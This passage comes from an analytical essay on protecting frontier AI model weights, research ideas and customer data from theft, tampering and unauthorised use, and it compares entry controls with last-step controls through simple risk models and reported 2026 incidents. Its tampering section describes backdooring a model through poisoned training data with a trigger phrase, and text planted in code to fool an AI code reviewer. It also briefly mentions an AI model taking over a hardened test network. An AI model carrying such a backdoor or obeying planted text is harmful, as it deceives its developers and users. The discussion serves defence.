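- poisoning training data so that a model later collects and releases secrets.

The 20 experts in the study considered several of the 44 attack vectors feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and careless talk. These are expert judgments, not counts of actual thefts, but two incidents at OpenAI fit them.

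In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. No public evidence shows that the hacker reached any weights. Blocking the hacker at entry would have kept those messages private, which stronger protection of the weights would not have done.

The second case involves an alleged insider. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and that the FBI is exploring whether the aim was to steal information for a foreign government. If the accusation is true, neither early network controls nor encrypting the weights would have helped, because the engineer already had access to the building.

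### Limiting what each person knows

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless argue that companies can protect their ideas well enough to make a difference. Their main method is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that each person sees only the parts they need. They propose five levels, each of which adds to the measures below it and to RAND's existing measures for weights:

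| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection on the network and on key computers |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sensitive research stays within the teams that need it; formal exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
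| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Disconnected networks for sensitive work; soundproof rooms; false details planted to trace leaks |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

A company can choose different levels for different assets, for instance level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

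The claim that protection is practical is convincing for the first two levels, which most companies handling sensitive research could put in place quickly. Level 3 takes more work, but a company using it would still look like a normal company. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live and work, and the researchers expect them to hurt productivity more than the equivalent levels for weights. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that these measures were necessary against strong attackers and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the ideas were worth protecting this way.

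The states that could make the best use of stolen methods are also the hardest to stop with practical levels of security. A company can reduce the burden of protection by concentrating on a few secrets. Some ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers them, so they don't justify years of restrictions.

The company's own AI tools are also a new weakness in compartments. A coding assistant that can search all of the company's code may reveal one team's methods to someone on another team who lacks permission to see them.

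### Customer data and employees' accounts

Customers' conversations, contact details and account records are mostly on systems that don't hold weights, so encrypting the weights doesn't protect them. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that would keep data hidden from the host machine. This last-step measure could protect a customer's request while the model answers it, but not a saved copy of the conversation or a list of customers in a sales database.

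Stolen logins can give a thief access to much more than the weights. Yildirim mentions a recent "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. If employees use such accounts for work, their saved conversations could contain code or research plans, which an intruder could read without entering a research system.

### Using a model without stealing it

A small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its restricted release of the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they talked on a private Discord channel and guessed the model's web address.

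The group made an informed guess. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. So a breach at one supplier helped people misuse access given to another.

An unauthorized group with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it continuously, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the case. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

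The accounts describe use of the model and no copying of its weights, so the controls on reading, decrypting and removing the weights had nothing to stop. Anthropic's own perimeter controls would not have helped much either, because the group came in through a contractor's legitimate access. A security specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called this a supply chain problem that "perimeter-centric security has always underestimated". The better remedy is to check the individual user and device on every request, as zero trust does, so that a contractor's access and a correct address are not enough to use the model.

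Unauthorised use does less lasting damage than theft because the developer can still monitor the model and close the account. But Anthropic had restricted this model because of its hacking abilities, and an AI-run attack may take less than a day, so an intruder could finish one before the account is closed.

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the reasons to protect a model's outputs. An egress limit designed for weights would hardly affect distillation, because a million one-page answers come to about 3 GB, a tiny part of what a large service sends out each day. If an ordinary paying customer does the copying, there is also no intrusion to stop. Investigating suspicious customer accounts would work better, and it also helps against thieves who smuggle out weights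 in answers.

### Tampering and destruction

Some attackers would rather change a model than copy it. If they can add examples to the training data, they may be able to teach the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code, for example. Attackers who can replace the weights file can train this behaviour into a copy and swap it for the original.

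Some controls that assume a breach also help against tampering with the weights. A weight enclave that runs only signed programs makes it hard for an intruder to alter the weights inside it. A developer can record a hash of the finished weights and have every machine check the weights against it before loading them, which would reveal a substitution. However, this check can't reveal a backdoor that the model learned during training, because the developer computed the hash from weights that already contained it. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help, since the attacker only needs to get data in.

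Attackers may be able to poison training data without breaking in, for instance by publishing web pages or code that they expect the developer to collect. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose sending all outside data to a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automatic detectors would screen the data there, and people would review at least a sample of the suspicious or unclear items. Data that failed these checks would not enter the internal systems.

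The draft acknowledges that today's detectors can't reliably catch sophisticated attackers and calls this an open research problem. Human review helps little if people look only at what the detectors flag, because they never see the poisoned data that the detectors miss. The draft recommends more research into detection, but that research may not succeed in time.

Tampering can also lead to theft. Thiergart and colleagues warn that malicious code may contain text designed to fool an AI model that reviews code. If such a model helps approve changes to the systems around the weights, an attacker who fools it could weaken the last-step controls. Requiring human approval for those changes would reduce this risk.

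An attacker can also destroy the weights or make them unusable, and some protections against theft can increase this risk. Keeping very few copies gives a thief fewer chances, but it leaves fewer copies to restore from. Encryption adds another target, because a company that loses every copy of the decryption key also loses the weights. The solution is to keep at least one offline backup of the weights and the key, under the same approval rules as the originals.

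Strict security rules can keep people from repairing a system quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this at their fifth level, which allows no exceptions to the rules even when systems are down.

A company will notice missing weights immediately and can restore them from a backup, but it may not notice a subtle change to them for months. By then the altered model may have helped to write code or train its successor, especially at the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues consider, where AI models do much of the research.

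### Cathedral's 12 hours at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to find ways into the company's internal systems. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers for finding flaws. Yildirim, citing the Washington Post's account of a draft report by Cathedral, writes that the agents needed less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models.

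Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. It said Cathedral had reached parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software, so the 12 hours may leave out much of the effort.

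Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the supplier fixed it.

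Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk to national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done, which would break the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. 凤凰网 reports that he thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he considered this difficult for every company.

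The weights stayed safe after the intruders got in, but the case provides almost no evidence about how well the controls around the weights would have held, because none of these accounts describes a sustained attempt on them. The failed attacks on Anthropic's own software came before the successful entry, and Cathedral claims to have deliberately limited what it touched afterwards.

The case is better evidence about how intruders get in. Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attack, but a supplier's software did not. It also shows that an intruder can reach sensitive material without going near the weights. If the Slack messages described unpublished training methods, even a perfect enclave for the weights would have left an important secret exposed.

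### How other assets change the comparison

If only the weights matter, halving the chance of a foothold is worth exactly as much as halving the chance that an intruder near the weights can take them. Other assets upset this balance. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of gaining a foothold, and give each possible loss an invented value:

| What the intruder does | Chance, once inside | Loss if it happens | Average loss per intruder |
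|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the weights | 4% | 100 | 4 |
| Takes research ideas | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Takes customer data | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Tampers with a model | 2% | 50 | 1 |

The average loss per intruder is 14, so the average loss per attack is 7. Halving the chance of a foothold saves 3.5. Halving the chance that an intruder close to the weights can take them saves only 1, because the other losses stay the same.

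The result depends on how much worse the theft of the weights would be than the other losses. If it did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, halving the chance of a foothold would prevent 12.5 units of expected harm and better last-step protection would prevent 10. Somebody who fears that a stolen model could help to build weapons may reasonably think the theft would be even worse than that, in which case the other assets hardly affect the choice.

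Early disruption also protects these assets only when the attacker has to break into the company. Each of them can be lost in another way:

| Loss | How it can happen without an intrusion into the company |
|---|---|
| Research ideas | An employee talks too freely or moves to a competitor |
| Customer data | Intruders break into a supplier that holds a copy |
| Unauthorised use of a model | A contractor misuses valid access |
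| Copying through answers | A customer collects them through an ordinary account |
| Tampering | The developer collects poisoned data from the internet |

Companies also leak secrets by accident, without any intrusion. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts two such leaks at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and later that month the company mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code.

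Against break-ins, blocking the intruder at entry protects customer data, research and weights all at once, which last-step protection can't easily match. A developer could build separate enclaves for its customer data and its most valuable research, but each would need its own approvals, monitoring and staff, and people who use that material every day would have to work inside them. Catching an intruder moving between systems protects whatever they haven't yet reached, so the assets other than weights also strengthen the case for detection inside the network.

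## How to divide effort between entry and the last steps

A developer with an extra million dollars for security, or permission to inconvenience its researchers a little more, has to decide which steps of an attack to use it against. A simple numerical model shows which facts the decision depends on. All its numbers are invented, because nobody publishes the real ones.

### A plain chain

Suppose attackers make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of gaining a foothold (*e*). An intruder with a foothold has a 30% chance of reaching the systems that hold the weights (*m*), and then a 50% chance of reading, decrypting and removing them (*l*). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

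*R* = 1 − (1 − *e* × *m* × *l*)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.9925⁵⁰ ≈ 31%.

Halving any one of the three chances reduces the yearly risk to 17%, so a plain chain favours neither end.

It matters whether a control removes a fraction of the attacker's chance or a number of percentage points. Cutting *e* by two points, from 5% to 3%, lowers the yearly risk to 20%, while cutting *l* by two points, from 50% to 48%, lowers it only to 30%. Removing a point lowers the risk more where the attacker's chance is already small, though the last few points are usually the hardest to remove.

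Anyone who wants to favour entry or the last steps has to show a specific flaw in the plain chain. Three changes to it are realistic enough to matter.

### People and suppliers who start inside

Bribed employees and compromised suppliers skip the entry stage. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone who can already reach the weight systems tries to steal the weights, and that this person also has a 50% chance of beating the last steps. The total risk rises to 35%. Halving *e* now lowers it to 21%, and halving *l* lowers it to 19%, because only the last steps stop both kinds of thief.

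Halving *l* has only a small advantage of two percentage points, but the advantage grows as an insider attempt becomes more likely. If the chance of an insider attempt is 30%, halving *e* leaves a risk of 30%, while halving *l* leaves 23%. The advantage nearly disappears if the insider starts as an ordinary employee far from the weights, since the company can then also stop them on the way.

Many people who don't work for an AI developer have some access to its systems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, roughly 50,000 people had worked for vendors that supply human feedback on its models, and only the vendors had vetted them. Few of them would have had access to the weights, so a developer should base its estimate on the much shorter list of people and programs that can reach the weight systems.

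Employees with ordinary access can take valuable material. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Vetting reduces the chance that an insider tries to steal the weights. In the example where that chance is 10%, halving it lowers the total risk only from 35% to 33%, because most of the risk still comes from outsiders. Vetting becomes more valuable once the company has reduced the risk from outsiders.

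### A barrier that always holds or always fails

In the plain chain model, each attempt has an independent chance of success at every stage. That fits phishing, where each message may reach a more careless employee than the last, but not an attack on a protected chip. If the attacker knows a flaw in the chip, the attack works every time. Otherwise, it may never work.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the last barrier is faulty and always fails against this attacker, and that otherwise it always holds. Without the insider, the yearly risk is 27%, a little lower than before, because half the time no number of attempts will succeed. Halving *e* reduces the risk to 16%, and halving the chance that the barrier is faulty reduces it to 13%.

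The gap becomes much wider when attempts are cheap. An AI model took over AISI's hardened test network for a median of $168, so a determined attacker could afford 500 attempts a year instead of 50. The risk would then be 50%. Halving *e* would only reduce it to 49%, because the attacker would almost certainly still reach the barrier. Halving the chance of a faulty barrier would reduce the risk to 25%.

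This result depends on which stage has the same outcome on every attempt, not on which stage comes last. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the attacker knows a way in that always works, and no chance of entry otherwise, while the last steps succeed or fail independently on each attempt. With 50 attempts, the risk is 5%. Halving the chance that such a way in exists cuts the risk to 2.5%, but halving *l* only cuts it to 4.9%.

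The version with the all-or-nothing last barrier is probably closer to the truth for weights, because an attacker can try hundreds of employees, devices and suppliers at entry but faces only a few fixed designs near the weights. That favours spending on the last steps, but mainly on finding their faults before an attacker does. A second barrier with the same flaw would not stop an attacker who had already found it.

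### Controls that share a login system

Shared failures inside the company have the opposite effect and favor reducing *e*. If an intruder with a foothold in the plain chain has a 5% chance of capturing the login system, and capturing it gives them everything the later controls were protecting, the yearly risk is 38%. Halving *e* reduces that to 21%, while halving *l* reduces it only to 26%.

| Assumption | Yearly risk | After halving *e* | After halving the last-step risk |
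|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% chance of a thief who starts near the weights | 35% | 21% | 19% |
| Last barrier always holds or always fails | 27% | 16% | 13% |
| 5% chance that an intruder captures the login system | 38% | 21% | 26% |

Making the last steps independent of the login system lowers the risk from 38% to 34%, because an intruder who captures the login system can reach the weight systems but still has a 50% chance of failing there. The main benefit is that later improvements to the last steps regain their full effect, so halving either *e* or *l* lowers the risk to 19%. A developer whose last-step controls depend on the office login system should make them independent of it before buying more.

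### What a halving costs

In a plain chain, the cheapest halving is the best purchase, but the first halving at any stage usually costs less than the second. Suppose a company has $15 million to spend on entry and the last steps. Halving *e* costs $2 million the first time, $4 million the second and $8 million the third. Halving *l* costs $3 million, then $6 million, then $12 million.

| How the company spends up to $15 million | Halvings it can buy | Yearly risk |
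|---|---|---|
| Only on the last steps | 2 | 9.0% |
| Only on entry | 3 | 4.6% |
| On both | 4 | 2.3% |

Each halving at entry is cheaper than the corresponding halving at the last steps, yet the company does best by buying two at each end. Because each further halving costs more, the better choice changes as the company spends its budget. People who argue about which end deserves the budget often assume that one answer holds for all of it.

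Real costs are hard to estimate, partly because AI is changing them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers had shifted their use of AI from breaking into networks towards working inside them. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This suggests that keeping *m* low is becoming harder, though the figures measure how attackers use AI, not how often they succeed.

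Because an early block also protects other assets, halving *e* may be the better purchase even at a higher price.

### Attack graphs and the narrowest cut

A real network has many routes to the weights. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) models the routes as a graph, in which the points are machines or accounts and the lines between them are steps an attacker can take. Each unit of money spent on defending a line reduces the attacker's chance of crossing it to 1/*e*, or about 37%, of what it was. The attacker sees the graph and the spending, and takes the route most likely to succeed.

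On a single chain, only total spending matters, so this model gives the same result as the plain one. When there are several routes, money is best spent on the narrowest cut, the smallest set of lines that blocks every route. If four ways in all lead to one weight enclave, one unit spent at the enclave protects against every route as well as four units spread over the entrances.

The best general argument for last-step protection is that intruders can get in many ways, but a company may be able to route all access to the weights through the same few systems. Mandiant's figures for 2025 list eight named ways in, none accounting for more than a third of cases, and a company can't buy one control that covers them all.

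The argument for spending on the last steps weakens as the number of copies of the weights grows. If the developer runs the model in six data centres, each with its own guards and outbound connection, the cut at the weights has six lines and the cut at the entrances has four. By the same reasoning, the developer should then spend at entry. Some improvements, such as a better rule for releasing keys, cost the same however many sites there are, but guards and locked cages cost more with each site. It is therefore worth reducing the number of copies early, so that each dollar later spent on the last steps buys more protection.

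Abdallah and colleagues also studied defenders who misjudge probabilities as people often do, treating small chances as bigger than they are and large ones as smaller. Such defenders move money from the narrowest cut to lines where it does less good. A security team that buys a little of everything may be making this mistake. It may also have good reason to doubt its graph, since a forgotten backup or an unknown supplier connection is a route around the cut. The model assumes that the defender knows every route and that money works equally well everywhere, and neither assumption holds for a company whose network changes every week.

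### How much to spend and when to wait

The most widely cited model of security spending asks how much to spend in total. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), consider one set of information over one period. The chance of a breach starts at *v* and falls as spending, *z*, rises. They examine two formulas for it:

- *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*, where *α* and *β* measure how well the money works. With *β* at 1, each halving costs twice as much as the one before, as in the $15 million example.
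- *v*^(*αz* + 1). Here every halving costs the same, but it costs more when *v* is close to 1.

For both formulas, the company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would otherwise expect. If it had a 31% chance of losing something worth $1 billion, the limit would be about $115 million. Later researchers found other plausible formulas for which the limit doesn't hold.

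The second formula is more useful for dividing the budget. Under it, halving the chance of entry costs 6.6 times as much against an attacker who gets in 90% of the time as against one who gets in 50% of the time. Gordon and Loeb concluded that the most vulnerable information may not deserve the most money. An entry control that barely slows a state attacker may be a poor use of money against that attacker, even though entry is the company's weakest point.

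The 37% limit doesn't apply well to model weights. Gordon and Loeb assumed a company that cares only about its average loss, and they left out catastrophic losses. They also counted only the company's own loss. If a stolen model could help somebody build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people, and a company that followed the formula would spend too little.

In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Böhme and Moore consider when to add defences. An attacker repeatedly exploits whichever weakness is cheapest. The defender has only a rough idea which one that is, but each attack reveals a weakness that the defender can then fix. When the defender is uncertain enough, it can be sensible to defend a few things at first and add defences where attacks occur.

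This strategy requires the company to survive its early mistakes, and Böhme and Moore assume that each attack destroys only part of the asset's value. The theft of a leading model may destroy most of its value at once. A developer can still use the strategy at entry, provided that the last steps stop intruders while it learns. The company can then learn from a break-in to a sales database with only a bearable loss. Otherwise, it may first learn of a weakness when the model is stolen. Böhme and Moore also assume that the defender can repair a weakness before the next round, which is true of a mail filter but not of a chip.

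### A criminal gang and a state

All these calculations depend on the attacker. Suppose a state makes five attempts a year, each with a 60% chance of getting in and then a 50% chance of passing each later stage. The yearly risk is 56%. New entry controls might halve a criminal gang's chance of getting in but lower the state's only from 60% to 54%, which would leave the yearly risk from the state at 52%. Halving the state's chance at the last steps instead would lower that risk to 32%.

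How a developer divides its effort depends on which attackers it has chosen to plan for. Entry controls can provide a lot of protection for the effort against criminals. To stop states, a developer has to rely more on the later stages, provided it can make them more effective against a state.

Anthropic is the most explicit about this. Its 2025 standard covered hacktivists, criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities. Anthropic said then that further tests should confirm that the model would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm. It gave a different reason in February 2026, when its *Risk Report* (2026) stated that stopping them requires investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's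 August 2026 Risk Report* says that no leading developer could stop them.

The first explanation implied that that model did not need protection against states, while the later ones imply that such protection is not yet available. Both may have been true in 2025, but only the lack of available protection is a reason for the company to change how it divides its effort.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers protect the weights even against groups backed by leading states, and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4. It does not commit to meeting the recommendation alone, because a careful company that slowed down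 might fall behind careless ones.

The recommended level also seems too low for its purpose. A model that can do the work of an AI research team would surely be a top priority for leading states, and only SL5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say less about attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to a model's abilities. Safeguards must be in place before release at the "High" level, and must also cover development at the "Critical" level. Covering development makes sense for theft, because an intruder can steal a model before its release. But the security standard for "High" models does not specify which attackers it should stop, so outsiders can't judge whether its mix of controls is suitable. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls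 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company said it was preparing a new version and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of one of its own models, but the same restrictions should also hinder a human intruder.

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. It recommended SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with hardly any human involvement. The recommendations were for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them could depend on whether other companies did the same.

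### How Anthropic divides its effort

None of these companies publishes its security budget by stage. Anthropic's February risk report does list ten notable controls for its weights, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Stage | Controls |
|---|---|
| Entry | Approved software only; hardware login keys; approved devices only |
| Movement inside | Separate networks; hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts; limits on where privileged requests may come from; central monitoring |
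| Last steps | Approval by two people; limits on where weights may be stored; a cap on outbound data |

The ten controls are spread evenly across the stages of an attack, which makes sense against the attackers Anthropic plans for. The list doesn't show how much each control costs or how well it works. In its August assessment, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell which stages have the known gaps.

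Anthropic has given a long list of security improvements priority over a prototype with extreme security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link", which means getting many small things right. The company's main security goal is to complete a strong majority of the listed improvements by July 2027. It also planned to build a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of the prototype from 15 May to 30 September and moved the staff and resources to the list, because it expected that work to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

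By October Anthropic had built the prototype, tested how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and begun using some of the controls on its list. It had done little on the physical security originally part of the project. It also added data-centre security to the long list, because it was building more data centres of its own.

The May decision is defensible under the model's assumptions. Many of the small improvements probably halve a risk at low cost, and it is right to make those first when each further halving costs more. The weakest-link argument also applies to attackers who choose the easiest route. But removing the easy routes won't stop a state with the resources to try several difficult ones, and the postponed project was the one aimed at states. The delay was short, at four and a half months. Postponing the project would have been a much worse choice if it had involved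 ordering chips or starting a building.

The other projects Anthropic considered also cover every stage of an attack. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, which addresses insiders. Software that learns what normal activity looks like would help detect intruders between entry and the last steps. Confidential computing throughout a model's development concerns the last steps, as does a rule that even researchers use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. Anthropic chose the isolation prototype and a way to verify which weights produced a given answer. The verification guards against tampering more than theft.

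### Buildings, chips and vetted staff

A company can install an allowlist in months and change a key rule in an afternoon, but a shielded building or an accelerator that blocks access from its host takes longer. Thiergart and colleagues focused their first draft for SL5 on these slow items, ahead of many other controls the level would also need. They want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

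The draft calls for extensive preparations because it plans for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Entry controls alone cannot stop such an attacker, so the draft relies on isolated networks and on chips whose security features take years to develop.

The small model shows why preparing early can be worthwhile even for a company that doesn't need SL5 yet. Suppose the yearly risk of theft is 31% until the stronger protection is ready. A company that has prepared and needs six months to switch faces a 17% risk over that time, compared with 53% for one that starts from nothing and needs two years. If the unprepared company had to stop work to avoid that risk, it could lose its lead over its competitors.

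A developer that always buys the cheapest available way to halve its risk will keep choosing quick controls, and won't have started on the slow ones by the time it needs them. It should set aside part of its budget for slow controls, starting with inexpensive steps such as reserving a suitable site or telling chip makers what it needs.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that developers don't have time to move the whole supply chain to the United States or replace their many foreign engineers. Government security clearances take too long, strict division of knowledge would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to live next to a remote data centre. Developers would need other controls to compensate. A company that can't choose its suppliers freely or vet its staff to government standards has to assume a higher chance that an attacker starts inside, so the route that skips entry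 becomes more important in the model.

AI models that write and check code could help a company sign and test enclave software faster, but they can't speed up the construction of buildings. A company that expects much better AI tools within two years could reasonably postpone some software projects and work on buildings, hardware and staff first.

### Doubts about the plans

The timetable is a reason for doubt. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its long list of security improvements isn't due until July of that year, and the target in the SL5 draft is 2028 at the earliest. If those dates hold, the models that states most want to steal will exist for a year or more before anyone has a defence designed to stop a state.

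Progress has been gradual. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Both are outside estimates, but they are consistent with the security reviews that the Financial Times described in December. On the most generous reading of these estimates, developers have nearly reached the level suited to the attackers Anthropic already plans for.

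Companies may also fail to carry out their plans when doing so becomes expensive. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 version replaced that promise with public goals that the company can revise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique, describes the result as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The critique also notes that Anthropic says which of its own recommendations for the industry it expects to meet, and infers that the company probably doesn't expect to meet the others.

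That inference is fair for protection against states, since Anthropic says it can't yet provide it. But flexible goals are more useful than the critique suggests. The change of plan in May 2026 became public only because the company had published a goal with a date and then had to explain why it moved the date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind give outsiders much less to check.

A developer that adopts costly controls alone may lose ground to its rivals. It also can't easily prove to them how secure it is, because the details would help attackers, so rivals may suspect each other of cutting corners even when nobody is. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers secure their whole development environment against outside and inside threats, describe their security programmes in general terms, and have independent evaluators review their risk reports. Evaluators could be most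 useful if they saw real figures for the quantities that are made up in the small model: how many people and programs can reach the weights, how long hired attackers take to gain that access, and what happened when they tried the last steps.
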